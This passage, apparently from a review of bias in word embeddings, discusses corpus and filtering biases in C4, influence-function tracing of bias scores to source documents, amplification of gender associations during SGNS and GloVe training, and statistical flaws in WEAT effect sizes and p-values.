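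A larger corpus does not necessarily reduce bias. *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that sampling bias is a property of the whole corpus, while reporting bias is present in the documents themselves, so more documents of the same kind will contain it too. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) tested for reporting bias by asking people about the colours of objects and comparing their answers with the colours mentioned in text. By most measures, the match was worse for objects with one typical colour, which readers already know, than for objects with several.

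Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large language models overcome some of this bias about colour, whereas earlier studies had found that smaller models amplify it. Word2vec and GloVe learn only from co-occurrences within a short window, so they are unlikely to match the larger models. Increasing model size also has limits. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that models trained on image captions do poorly on the kinds of reasoning that captions leave out. Caption writers supplied more of the missing information when their instructions were changed.

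### Words as stand-ins for people

Bias tests use words to represent groups, and some words do this better than others. A first name used as a sign of ethnicity also reflects its bearers' ages and social class, and a rare name may reflect one famous person. If a newspaper prints a certain name mostly in reports about one murderer, the name will lie near unpleasant words in the embedding, whatever the newspaper's reporters think of the ethnic group. Surnames also represent some groups less reliably than others, which is why Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out of their surname lists.

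"He" is an imperfect proxy for men because many older texts use it for a person of either gender. Suppose a corpus describes 100 female and 100 male doctors, with one pronoun each, and also contains 200 general statements such as "a doctor must listen to his patients". "Doctor" then appears with 100 female pronouns and 300 male ones. If female and male pronouns are equally common in the whole corpus, the PMI difference for "doctor" is log 3, or about 1.1 towards men, although the individual doctors are evenly split. This is measurement bias if "he" is meant to count men. Historical bias is an equally reasonable label, because the convention came from a society that treated men as the default.

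The measures used in studies of corpora have the same problem. The classifier that Deas and colleagues used was trained on tweets. The native speakers found features of African American English in 44.7 per cent of the C4 documents to which it gave a 50 to 60 per cent probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23.0 per cent of those it rated above 90 per cent. Many of the documents it wrongly identified were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier to estimate that 0.07 per cent of C4 is in African American English. Unless the classifier also misses many documents in the dialect, the true share is lower.

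### What cleaning removes

The makers of C4 deleted every document that contained any word from a blocklist originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. The list includes slurs and obscenities but also "sex". The version of C4 without this filter has 395 million documents and 198 billion words and punctuation marks. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

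The losses were uneven:

| Dialect, according to the classifier | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The counts Deas and colleagues published for the two versions imply a similar figure for African American English, about 37 per cent. Because musicians' names affect the classifier's output, some of the removed pages were probably about rap music and not in the dialect. The 42 per cent figure is therefore an uncertain estimate for the dialect itself, but the gap between the groups is large.

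The blocklist removed much that its users did not intend to remove. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic and found that only 31 per cent belonged to largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Among documents mentioning the identities they checked, those mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample read by hand, 22 per cent of the deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

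Such a filter can change a word's associations as well as its frequency. If it deletes legal and medical pages that mention "gay", the word's remaining contexts will be less legal and medical. The filter also deletes pornography, which shifts the word's vector in a different direction, so the net effect is hard to predict. Dodge and colleagues compared the texts but did not train an embedding on each version.

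Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, often with similar results. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that select text by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia.

The vocabulary cut-off receives less attention, though it also disadvantages small groups. Training programs usually discard words that occur fewer than some minimum number of times. Brunet and colleagues set the minimum at 15, which left a vocabulary of 213,687 words from a *New York Times* corpus of 976 million words. A word that all writers in this corpus share needs to occur only once in 65 million words to get a vector. If a group wrote 0.07 per cent of the text, a word that only its members used would have to occur about once in every 46,000 words they wrote. Many names and dialect spellings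 would be too rare to get a vector, so a bias test could not measure anything about them.

### The same method on different texts

The same training method should give different results on different corpora if the choice of texts matters. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) compares embeddings trained separately on tweets from each of several US states and 99 countries. Some of the gender biases in these embeddings correlated with official statistics on gaps between women and men. This is evidence that the embeddings differ partly because the societies do. But with 23 statistics and several sets of words to compare, some correlations would appear by chance.

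Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe separately on Simple English Wikipedia, whose articles use plain language, and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They applied two versions of WEAT to each set of embeddings. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations across training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

| WEAT effect size | Simple English Wikipedia | *New York Times* |
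|---|---|---|
| Science and arts, male and female | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 1.14 ± 0.12 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.11 ± 0.21 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |

The gender scores for the newspaper and Wikipedia are close. The harmless preference for musical instruments over weapons is strong in the newspaper and absent from Wikipedia. However, the Wikipedia text has only 17 million words and may mention instruments and weapons too rarely to show whether its editors share the preference. The vectors also had 75 dimensions for Wikipedia and 200 for the newspaper, so the texts were not the only difference.

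Counting words in the corpus avoids the effects of differences in training. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points was only 4.5 in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera. The choice of sources can therefore change this association, even if no source contains a false statement.

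Choosing an edited source does not guarantee less bias. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained several sizes of BERT, an early contextual model, on either a web crawl or Wikipedia. Among the models trained on Wikipedia, the larger ones showed more gender stereotyping.

### Tracing a score to documents

These comparisons treat a corpus as a whole. Brunet and colleagues asked how much each document contributes to a bias score. They define the differential bias of a document p as

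Δₚ B = B(w) − B(w̃)

where B is the bias metric, w is the embedding trained on the full corpus and w̃ is the one trained without p. If the WEAT score falls from 1.14 to 1.13 when an article is removed, the article's differential bias is 0.01. A negative value means that the article had been holding the score down.

Finding these values by retraining the embedding once for each document would take far too long, because the newspaper corpus has 1.4 million articles. It would also fail for most articles, because scores vary between training runs by about 11 per cent of their average, while even the most influential article changes the score by only about half a per cent.

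Brunet and colleagues therefore used influence functions, a statistical technique that predicts how a trained model would change if its data changed slightly. Training minimizes the loss, so the slope of the loss is zero at the trained values. Removing the document changes the loss slightly, which leaves a small slope at those values. The distance to the new minimum is roughly this slope divided by the curvature. With a slope of 0.2 and a curvature of 10, for instance, the value moves by about 0.02.

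For many values at once, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian. For all the numbers in the newspaper embedding it would have about 86 million rows and as many columns. Brunet and colleagues made it manageable by holding everything in the GloVe loss constant except the word vectors. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's own row of co-occurrence counts, and the huge matrix splits into blocks of 200 by 200. The new vector for word i is approximately

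w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ [gᵢ(X̃) − gᵢ(X)]

Here X holds the original counts and X̃ the counts without the document. The slope and the curvature are

gᵢ(X) = Σⱼ 2 f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ) uⱼ

Hᵢ = Σⱼ 2 f(Xᵢⱼ) uⱼ uⱼᵀ

with the same symbols as in the GloVe loss. The procedure is then short:

1. Train GloVe once on the full corpus.
2. Subtract one document's co-occurrences from the matrix.
3. Use the formula to update the vectors of the seed words that occur in the document. WEAT depends on no other vectors, and the gender test has only 32 seed words.
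4. Recalculate the WEAT score and compare it with the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every document.

To check the predictions, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of documents and retrained the embeddings. For each corpus and test, they chose ten sets that they expected to have large effects, five in each direction. The r² between predicted and actual scores was at least 0.985 for all four combinations of corpus and test. Choosing extreme sets makes a high r² easier to reach, and the method underestimated the change when a score reversed its sign, though it still ranked the sets correctly. Removing the chosen sets changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with two of 36 for random sets.

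They also compared the method with a simpler one, which calculates WEAT directly from a table of PMI values (with negative values set to zero) and looks for the documents that change that score most. For the gender test on Wikipedia, removing the documents that each method selected had these effects on the GloVe score:

| Documents removed | Chosen by the PMI baseline | Chosen by influence functions |
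|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means that science words became associated with women and arts words with men. The fall of 4 per cent is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

The selected documents also affect the scores of other methods. Brunet and colleagues trained word2vec without the 10,000 newspaper articles that raised the GloVe score most, which made up less than 1 per cent of the corpus. They used the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, not SGNS. Its score fell from 1.35 to 0.11, while performance on a standard set of analogies did not change significantly. Since the articles had been chosen with GloVe, this is good evidence that the association depends on the texts and not just on one algorithm.

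### What an influential document is

The articles that raised the newspaper's bias score include obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Nothing suggests that these reports were wrong. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition, lowered the score even though it reported discrimination. Accurate reporting can therefore change measured bias in either direction.

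Differential bias shows which documents affect a given score, but not whether they describe the world correctly. It also doesn't separate historical bias from representation bias. An obituary page may include few women astronomers because few women entered the field in the 1930s, or because the editors overlooked those who did. Each obituary would have the same differential bias in either case.

The method also cannot assess texts left out of the corpus. A new document may contain word pairs that never co-occurred before, and the formula does not cover such pairs because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Representation bias comes largely from missing texts, so analyzing the included documents can give only indirect evidence of it.

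### Why rare seed words make the score fragile

Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers". "Astronomy" is the rarest of the eight science words in the newspaper corpus, and "hers" the rarest of the female words. Across the seed words, the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how far it moved when Brunet and colleagues removed documents.

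In the formula, Hᵢ is a sum over a word's co-occurrences, so it is small for a rare word, and dividing by a small curvature gives a large step. An article that uses a word ten times supplies a tenth of the evidence about it if the word occurs 100 times in the corpus, but only 0.01 per cent if it occurs 100,000 times. WEAT nevertheless gives every seed word in a list equal weight, so "hers" counts as much as "she". Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07 per cent of the newspaper corpus, reversed the score, so someone could manipulate it with a few well-chosen texts.

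Four of the 25 articles that lowered the score most, including the top one, are about oestrogen or hormone therapy. Brunet and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is a medical trial of those years, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), whose acronym becomes identical to the pronoun "hers" when a program converts the text to lower case. If so, part of the apparent link between women and science came from an acronym, which is a simple case of measurement bias.

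### Later work on data attribution

Researchers now call this kind of tracing "data attribution", and recent studies have improved and questioned it. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has many parameters relative to the data. The standard formula treats the curvature of the loss as fixed, although removing data changes it. For some simple models, they corrected this by dividing each estimate by 1 − h, where h measures how much the example affects the fit, so the estimate doubles when h = 0.5. They tested classifiers, not word embeddings, but Brunet and colleagues' formula also treats the curvature as fixed, which may be why it underestimated the change when scores reversed.

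Checking predictions by retraining language models takes a lot of computing, about 5,700 hours on graphics processors in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. The examples the functions found were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. The hormone articles may be a similar case, since they affect a gender score without being about women in science.

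*IF-GUIDE* (2025) extends the approach from measuring bias to training models, by finding examples that promote toxic language and suppressing their influence. Other biases are harder to trace. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied answers that a model repeats when many would do, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. They searched the model's fine-tuning data for an example that could explain each of 1,590 such answers, and found one for only a small fraction. They suspect that most come from patterns spread over many examples. These are not social biases, and a text search could miss an influence that a calculation would find. But if millions of sentences each slightly supported a stereotype, it too would have no identifiable source document.

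*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make about the data.

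## Algorithmic bias: what training adds to the text's associations

A training algorithm can change associations even when nothing is wrong with the corpus. It can give a word a lean towards "she" or "he" that is absent from the text, which is algorithmic bias in Mehrabi and colleagues' sense. It can also strengthen a lean already in the text, which is learning bias if Suresh and Guttag's term covers exaggerated associations as well as unequal error rates. Calling an algorithm biased can mean either, and the two claims need different evidence.

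*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with software that scores the work of English language learners, measures amplification by subtraction: the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the training data. For embeddings, the difference alone does not separate adding from amplifying. A word whose lean grows from 0 to 0.3 changes as much as one whose lean grows from 0.3 to 0.6, so the starting value matters too:

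| Lean in the corpus | Lean in the vectors | What training did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Added a bias |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Amplified a bias |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Weakened a bias |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | Reversed a bias |

A reversal counts as algorithmic bias because the text does not lean in the new direction. To fill in such a table for a real word, a researcher must measure the corpus and the vectors on the same scale, but PMI differences and cosines are on different scales.

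### How training can change an association

Compression is the most general cause. Suppose that "nurse", "midwife" and "radiographer" are equally associated with "hospital", at 2 on some scale. In the text, "nurse" and "midwife" also lean towards "she" by 2, while "radiographer" has no lean. Two dimensions would be enough to store these values exactly. With only one dimension, each word gets a single number, "hospital" and "she" get one each, and the products have to stand for the associations. The best least-squares fit gives these results:

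| Word | Lean towards "she" in the text | Lean after compression |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 1.73 |
| midwife | 2 | 1.73 |
| radiographer | 0 | 0.97 |

"Radiographer" acquires a female lean because it shares a context with two female-leaning words, which lose some of their own lean. If "radiographer" had started with a lean of 0.5, the fit would have raised it to 1.18. The same process can therefore add a bias or amplify one, depending on what the text contains. Real embeddings have far more dimensions than this example, but they also have to represent far more words.

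Levy and Goldberg showed what SGNS aims at when the number of dimensions is unlimited, but not which approximation it reaches with a few hundred. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked this out for a close relative of SGNS. They replaced the loss with a simpler polynomial and chose weights that make every pair of words count equally. With equal weights on real and random pairs, the vectors then approximate

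M(i, j) = 2 × [P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i) × P(j)]

Like PMI, this measure is zero for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, but it stays between −2 and 2. A pair that co-occurs at four times the chance rate gets 1.2, close to its PMI of 1.39. A pair at a hundred times the chance rate gets 1.96, although its PMI is 4.6. The measure therefore reduces the strongest associations most, before any compression.

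The model then learns this matrix one direction at a time, strongest first, until it has used all its dimensions. On Wikipedia, the top three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. Differences between paired words, such as "went" and "going", depended on a few strong directions, and many weaker ones contributed mostly noise. The simplified method solved 65.1 per cent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0 per cent for SGNS. Vectors from a least-squares fit to the PMI matrix solved only 8.4 per cent. Karkada and colleagues did not test for social bias, but their results cast doubt on PMI as a guide to what SGNS vectors should contain.

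*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) analyses an imaginary vocabulary in which each word is defined by a set of yes-or-no attributes. The PMI matrix of this vocabulary has roughly one large component for each attribute and little else. If gender works like such an attribute in real text, compression would keep it and discard details that distinguish a word from similar ones. This would help explain why short vectors preserve gender so well.

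Shared neighbours can also strengthen an association. For example, "nurse" can move closer to "she" because both occur near words such as "pregnancy". Rekabsaz and West (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, object that this brings unrelated concepts into a bias score. They used embedding models to estimate direct co-occurrence instead, and their scores matched US employment statistics better. Leaving out shared neighbours also made the bias look more severe, especially towards women in a few occupations.

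GloVe's loss gives less weight to word pairs that rarely occur together, so the model can fit them less closely. An error on a pair that occurs once adds about a thirtieth as much to the loss as the same error on a pair that occurs 100 times. If "radiographer" appears near "she" only once or twice, its more frequent contexts largely determine its vector.

The context window is harder to classify because its size changes the co-occurrence counts themselves. In "the nurse told the boy that he could go", a window of five words on either side of "nurse" includes "he", which refers to the boy, but a window of two does not. The associations in the corpus therefore depend on the window size, and a fair comparison between the corpus and the trained embeddings has to use the same window for both.

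### Comparing the corpus with the vectors

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found a way to put the text and the vectors on one scale. Their paper also criticises WEAT and proves a theorem about debiasing by projection, but its measure of association is what matters here. For a word w and a gendered pair x and y, the relational inner product association, or RIPA, is

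RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

This is a projection onto a gender direction, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, except that w keeps its original length. Scaling every vector to length 1 would destroy the link with PMI.

That link starts from Levy and Goldberg's result. If SGNS fitted the corpus perfectly, the dot product of w with the context vector for x, minus its dot product with the context vector for y, would be the PMI difference, log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)]. RIPA uses word vectors for x and y, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that each context vector equals the word vector multiplied by a constant λ. Finally, the length |x − y| can also be calculated from counts, which gives

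expected RIPA(w) = log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)] / √(λ × [α − PMI(x, y) − log P(x, y)])

where α is a negative constant that depends on the model. They set λ to 1, which earlier work suggested, and α to −1, which best fitted the actual distances between the gendered words.

In the invented corpus from the beginning, "nurse" is four times as likely near "she" as near "he", so the numerator is 1.39. If PMI(she, he) and log P(she, he) add up to −10, the denominator is √(10 − 1) = 3 and the expected RIPA is 0.46. If the trained vectors gave 0.92, SGNS would have doubled the association.

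Ethayarajh and colleagues trained SGNS on Wikipedia and averaged RIPA over the ten gendered word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. They compared stereotyped words, words that are gendered by definition, and a random sample of other words that occur at least 10,000 times. The group figures below are averages of absolute values. For single words, a negative value means the word leans female.

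| Words | Expected from the corpus | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |

The average change for the random sample, −0.006, was not significant (p = 0.84). Since most of the vocabulary resembles this sample, SGNS does not make most words more gendered on average. But it nearly doubled the lean of the stereotyped words and more than doubled that of words gendered by definition. The lean of "nurse" grew more than fivefold.

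Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to shared neighbours. This would explain why words such as "queen" and "mom", which share many contexts with other female words, changed most. But the experiment compared text with vectors and did not vary the influence of shared neighbours, so the explanation is a plausible guess.

Individual words changed by large amounts in both directions, which the averages don't show. "Doctor" lost more than half of its lean, and "architect" went from slightly female to slightly male. "Architect" looks like algorithmic bias in the strict sense, because the text has no male lean to amplify. But it shifted by only 0.225, and in the random sample "ballpark" became 0.204 less male and "hormonal" 0.225 more female. Reconstruction error could explain all three shifts, but it is much less likely to explain the shift of 0.858 in "nurse".

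### How secure the result is

The size of the amplification depends on λ. If λ were 0.25, every figure in the corpus column would double, and SGNS would have weakened the gender associations of both the stereotyped words (from 0.506 to 0.450) and the random sample (from 0.250 to 0.119). Whatever the value of λ, the stereotyped words were about twice as gendered as the random sample in the corpus and nearly four times as gendered in the vectors. The safest reading is that SGNS made stereotyped words stand out more from the rest of the vocabulary.

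The choice of words probably exaggerates the effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the stereotyped words from Bolukbasi and colleagues' analogies, which a program had generated from word2vec vectors. Those analogies were more likely to include words whose gender associations word2vec tends to exaggerate. A list of occupations drawn from employment statistics would be a fairer sample.

A deeper problem is the assumption that undistorted vectors would match PMI. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared word2vec vectors with those predicted from PMI for the 10,000 most common words in a small corpus. The correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. According to Karkada and colleagues, such gaps arise because the loss hardly changes over a wide region, so training stops far from the PMI solution. A departure from PMI may therefore be a normal feature of SGNS rather than an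 error, though it can still exaggerate a stereotype.

Much less is known about GloVe. Its expected RIPA also contains the constants that the algorithm learns for x and y, which makes the comparison with the corpus harder to interpret. The formula would be the same as for SGNS if these constants equalled the logarithms of the word counts, but that equality is a conjecture. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran their experiment only on SGNS, so their amplification figures shouldn't be applied to the GloVe vectors in which Caliskan and colleagues found human-like biases.

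### Dimensions and random seeds

Researchers can also study training by keeping the corpus fixed and changing only the settings. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained skip-gram vectors with different numbers of dimensions on 23,000 Wikipedia articles and calculated Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias for a list of professions. They also calculated it for published GloVe vectors. Direct bias fell steeply as the number of dimensions grew. It varied more with the settings than with the corpus, and whether Twitter or Wikipedia text looked more biased could depend on the number of dimensions.

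It would be wrong to conclude that longer vectors are fairer. Mirzaev and colleagues found that cosines between random pairs of words shrink in the same way, and they suspect that geometry explains most of the decline. The average absolute cosine between random directions in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)):

| Dimensions | Average absolute cosine by chance |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
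| 300 | 0.05 |

Random vectors with 100 dimensions would thus have a direct bias of about 0.08, the figure that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for the 300-dimensional Google News vectors. The ranking of the professions was more stable than their scores, and was similar across embeddings with 128 or more dimensions.

A random seed sets the starting values of the vectors and other chance elements of training. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained SGNS and GloVe with 32 seeds each on three corpora, two from Reddit and one from Wikipedia. They measured how well the runs agreed on words' gender bias scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all runs give the same scores. Most words had a correlation above 0.6, which counts as at least moderate agreement. For SGNS on Wikipedia, only 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary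 fell below 0.5, and the share among common words was a tenth of that.

The choice between SGNS and GloVe accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in how repeatable a word's score was, and the choice of corpus for 1 per cent. These figures concern the stability of scores, not their size, so they do not mean that algorithms cause more bias than texts do. Du and colleagues used each program's default settings, with a window of 5 for SGNS and 15 for GloVe, so the 18 per cent includes the effects of those settings.

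Test scores averaged over several words also vary between runs. In Brunet and colleagues' newspaper embeddings, this variation is large enough to obscure small differences between embeddings but far too small to cast doubt on the association between men and science.

Contextual models may be less stable. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared training runs that differed only in their seeds and found a correlation of about 0.60 between their bias scores for individual professions. A test of overall performance might not reveal such differences. In a simple model analysed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), nearly all random starting choices lead to the same average error, yet the errors of any two of the resulting models can be almost unrelated.

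### Bias or noise

Changes in a score from seed to seed can be called noise if they cancel out on average. Only a shift that remains after averaging over many seeds is systematic and can be a bias of the algorithm. By this standard, the instability of rare words is noise. The decline in direct bias with more dimensions is systematic, but it also occurs for random pairs, so it is little evidence about gender.

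This distinction is more useful to researchers than to users. A company that downloads a published embedding gets the result of one training run. If chance moved "architect" towards "he" in that run, every product built on the embedding will contain the same shift. Users can't average it out unless someone has trained the embedding with other seeds, so a product may rank an architect too low because of it.

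Some uncertainty would remain even if every run agreed, because rare words supply little evidence about where their vectors belong. Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, estimate it for GloVe. They hold the context vectors and constants fixed, so that finding a word's vector becomes a weighted regression on its row of co-occurrence counts. The variance of the vector for word i is then

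Σᵢ = σᵢ² × [Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) uⱼ uⱼᵀ]⁻¹

where σᵢ² measures how badly the vector fits its counts. The matrix in brackets is half the curvature matrix that Brunet and colleagues used to trace bias to documents, so rare words have large variances.

Vallebueno and colleagues applied this method to twentieth-century American English. The WEAT score for gender and career or family words was higher than the score for gender and science or arts words, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.11). They also estimated bias against Asian surnames in each decade and found no significant trend. They recommend checking the trends that Garg and colleagues reported in the same way. The method is limited because it treats the corpus as fixed. With 300 dimensions, it can also estimate a variance for only 36 per cent of the words in a *New York Times* corpus, because the others have too few distinct neighbours.

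The variance also measures only how closely the vectors fit the counts. A vector could have a small variance and still exaggerate a stereotype if the loss function consistently favoured that result. The most direct test would be to train SGNS and GloVe on the same corpus with many seeds, average the results and compare them with the co-occurrence counts at the same window size.

### Amplification in other models

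Recent theory makes it plausible that ordinary training favours whatever is most common. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that learns from a majority and a minority. Training tends to lead first to a "stereotypical" solution that ignores features specific to the minority, and the paper derives a minimum amount of further training needed to get past it. This would resemble the amplification in SGNS if the majority were sentences about female nurses and the minority sentences about male ones, but the paper's experiments used tabular data and images rather than text.

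Training can also shrink a gap. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared one model trained on two groups with separate models for each group. They defined amplification as the joint model's gap in error between the groups divided by the gap between the separate models. In their theory, this ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size, and it can also fall below 1. They confirmed that it can fall below 1 using coloured pictures of digits, with 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones mislabelled. The joint model had a smaller error gap between the colours than the separate models did. These results concern errors rather than associations such as the lean of "nurse", so they show only that the direction of the effect depends on the model and the data.

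Greater depth seems to increase bias amplification in image generators. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes models trained on unequal numbers of pictures of the digits 6 and 9. The smallest model nearly reproduced the proportions, while deeper ones exaggerated them, and the number of parameters did not explain the difference. SGNS and GloVe do not have deep stacks of layers, so any amplification in them must have another cause.

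Speech translation provides a result closer to the "radiographer" example. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined whether translation models give each term the gender it most often has in the training data. Masculine forms were more common in the data overall, but the models did not closely follow the pattern for individual terms. They seem to have learned the overall tendency and applied it even to terms that did not follow it in the data.

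A feature that accounts for a large share of the variation in a model's vectors is not necessarily more important to what the model does. According to *Representation biases* (2025), simpler and more common features, which models tend to learn earlier, dominate the representations, and this misleads analysts who use methods such as principal component analysis. Bolukbasi and colleagues used that method to find their gender direction, so a large gender component may partly reflect how common and simple gender cues are in text.

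*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines ClinicalBERT, a contextual model for medical notes. It reports a "contradiction rate" of 65.6 per cent between the model's associations and its corpus, rising to 80 per cent for Black patients, and concludes that most of the bias comes from the model rather than the data. But ClinicalBERT was built by further training a model that had already learned from general text, so an association missing from the medical notes could come from that earlier text. SGNS and GloVe usually start from random numbers, so comparing their associations with the training corpus covers all the text they learned from.

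## Evaluation bias: how tests of embeddings mislead

Comparing an embedding with its corpus or a census works only if the bias score is valid. A score can mislead even when nothing is wrong with the vectors, which the taxonomies call evaluation bias. Their usual example is a face-recognition benchmark with too few dark-skinned people.

The obvious way to fix an image benchmark that leaves out some groups of people is to add photographs of them. Each photograph has a correct label, and the collection has a population it should resemble. An embedding test consists of seed words and a formula, and there is no population of "science words" from which to draw a fair sample and no cosine known to be correct.

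An embedding test can report an association that the vectors do not contain, or miss one that they do. Even when it measures the vectors correctly, the result may not help a developer predict how the product that uses them will behave. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) recommends judging bias measures by two standards from psychological testing, reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the measurement is repeated, and construct validity is whether the measure captures what it is supposed to.

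### Two flaws in WEAT

WEAT compares average cosines between lists of target words and attribute words. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that it can find a bias in words that have none, if the attribute words differ in frequency. Take one male attribute word x, one female attribute word y, and a target word w whose vector has the same dot product, m, with both. If the vectors fit the corpus perfectly, this means that w leans neither way in the text. But WEAT uses cosines, so it divides by the lengths of the vectors:

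s(w) = m / (|w| × |x|) − m / (|w| × |y|) = (m / |w|) × (1/|x| − 1/|y|)

Unless m is zero, the score is zero only if x and y have the same length. Earlier work had found, both in theory and in experiments, that the squared length of a word's vector is roughly a straight-line function of the logarithm of its frequency:

|x|² ≈ c₁ log p(x) + c₂

Here p(x) is the word's share of the corpus, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Equal lengths therefore require equal frequencies.

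Suppose that the vector for "he" has length 5 and the vector for "she" length 4, so that the last bracket in the formula for s(w) is 1/5 − 1/4 = −0.05. Suppose also that m/|w| is 2.0 and 1.8 for two arts words and 1.2 and 1.0 for two science words, because arts words occur more often in writing about people of either gender. The scores are then −0.10 and −0.09 for the arts words and −0.06 and −0.05 for the science words. All four words are perfectly balanced in the text, yet the effect size is 1.68, close to the maximum of 1.73 for four words, and would be read as a sign that science is male and the arts are female. Shortening the vector for "he" to 4.1 would shrink all four scores but leave the effect size at 1.68, because the bracket cancels. In real vectors, where no word is perfectly balanced, larger differences would outweigh the effect of such a small gap in length.

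Ethayarajh and colleagues think this flaw often goes unnoticed in gender tests because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. They worry more about lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words. But the Wikipedia counts for "he" and "she" are far from equal.

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) questions whether vector length matters for fairness. Programs that cluster documents or compare texts often use cosines directly, and by that measure the words in the example really are closer to "she". Whether the bias WEAT finds here is spurious depends on whether "bias" means co-occurrence in the text or closeness in the vector space.

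The other flaw is in the effect size. With one word in each target list, call the two scores s₁ and s₂. Each lies half their difference away from the mean, so the population standard deviation is |s₁ − s₂|/2, and

effect size = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

Any difference at all, however small, gives the largest possible value. (With the sample standard deviation the result is always 1.41 or −1.41.) Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how easily this can make everyday words look gendered:

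| Target words | Attribute words | Difference in scores | Effect size | p-value | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more male |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more female |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2 | 0 | "Dog" is more male |
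| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | "Dog" is more female |

The p-values are as uninformative as the effect sizes. The p-value is the share of possible splits of the words into two lists that give a larger difference than the real split. Two words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value is always 0 or 0.5. Listing "boyish" before "girlish" would change the result from "inconclusive" to "significant".

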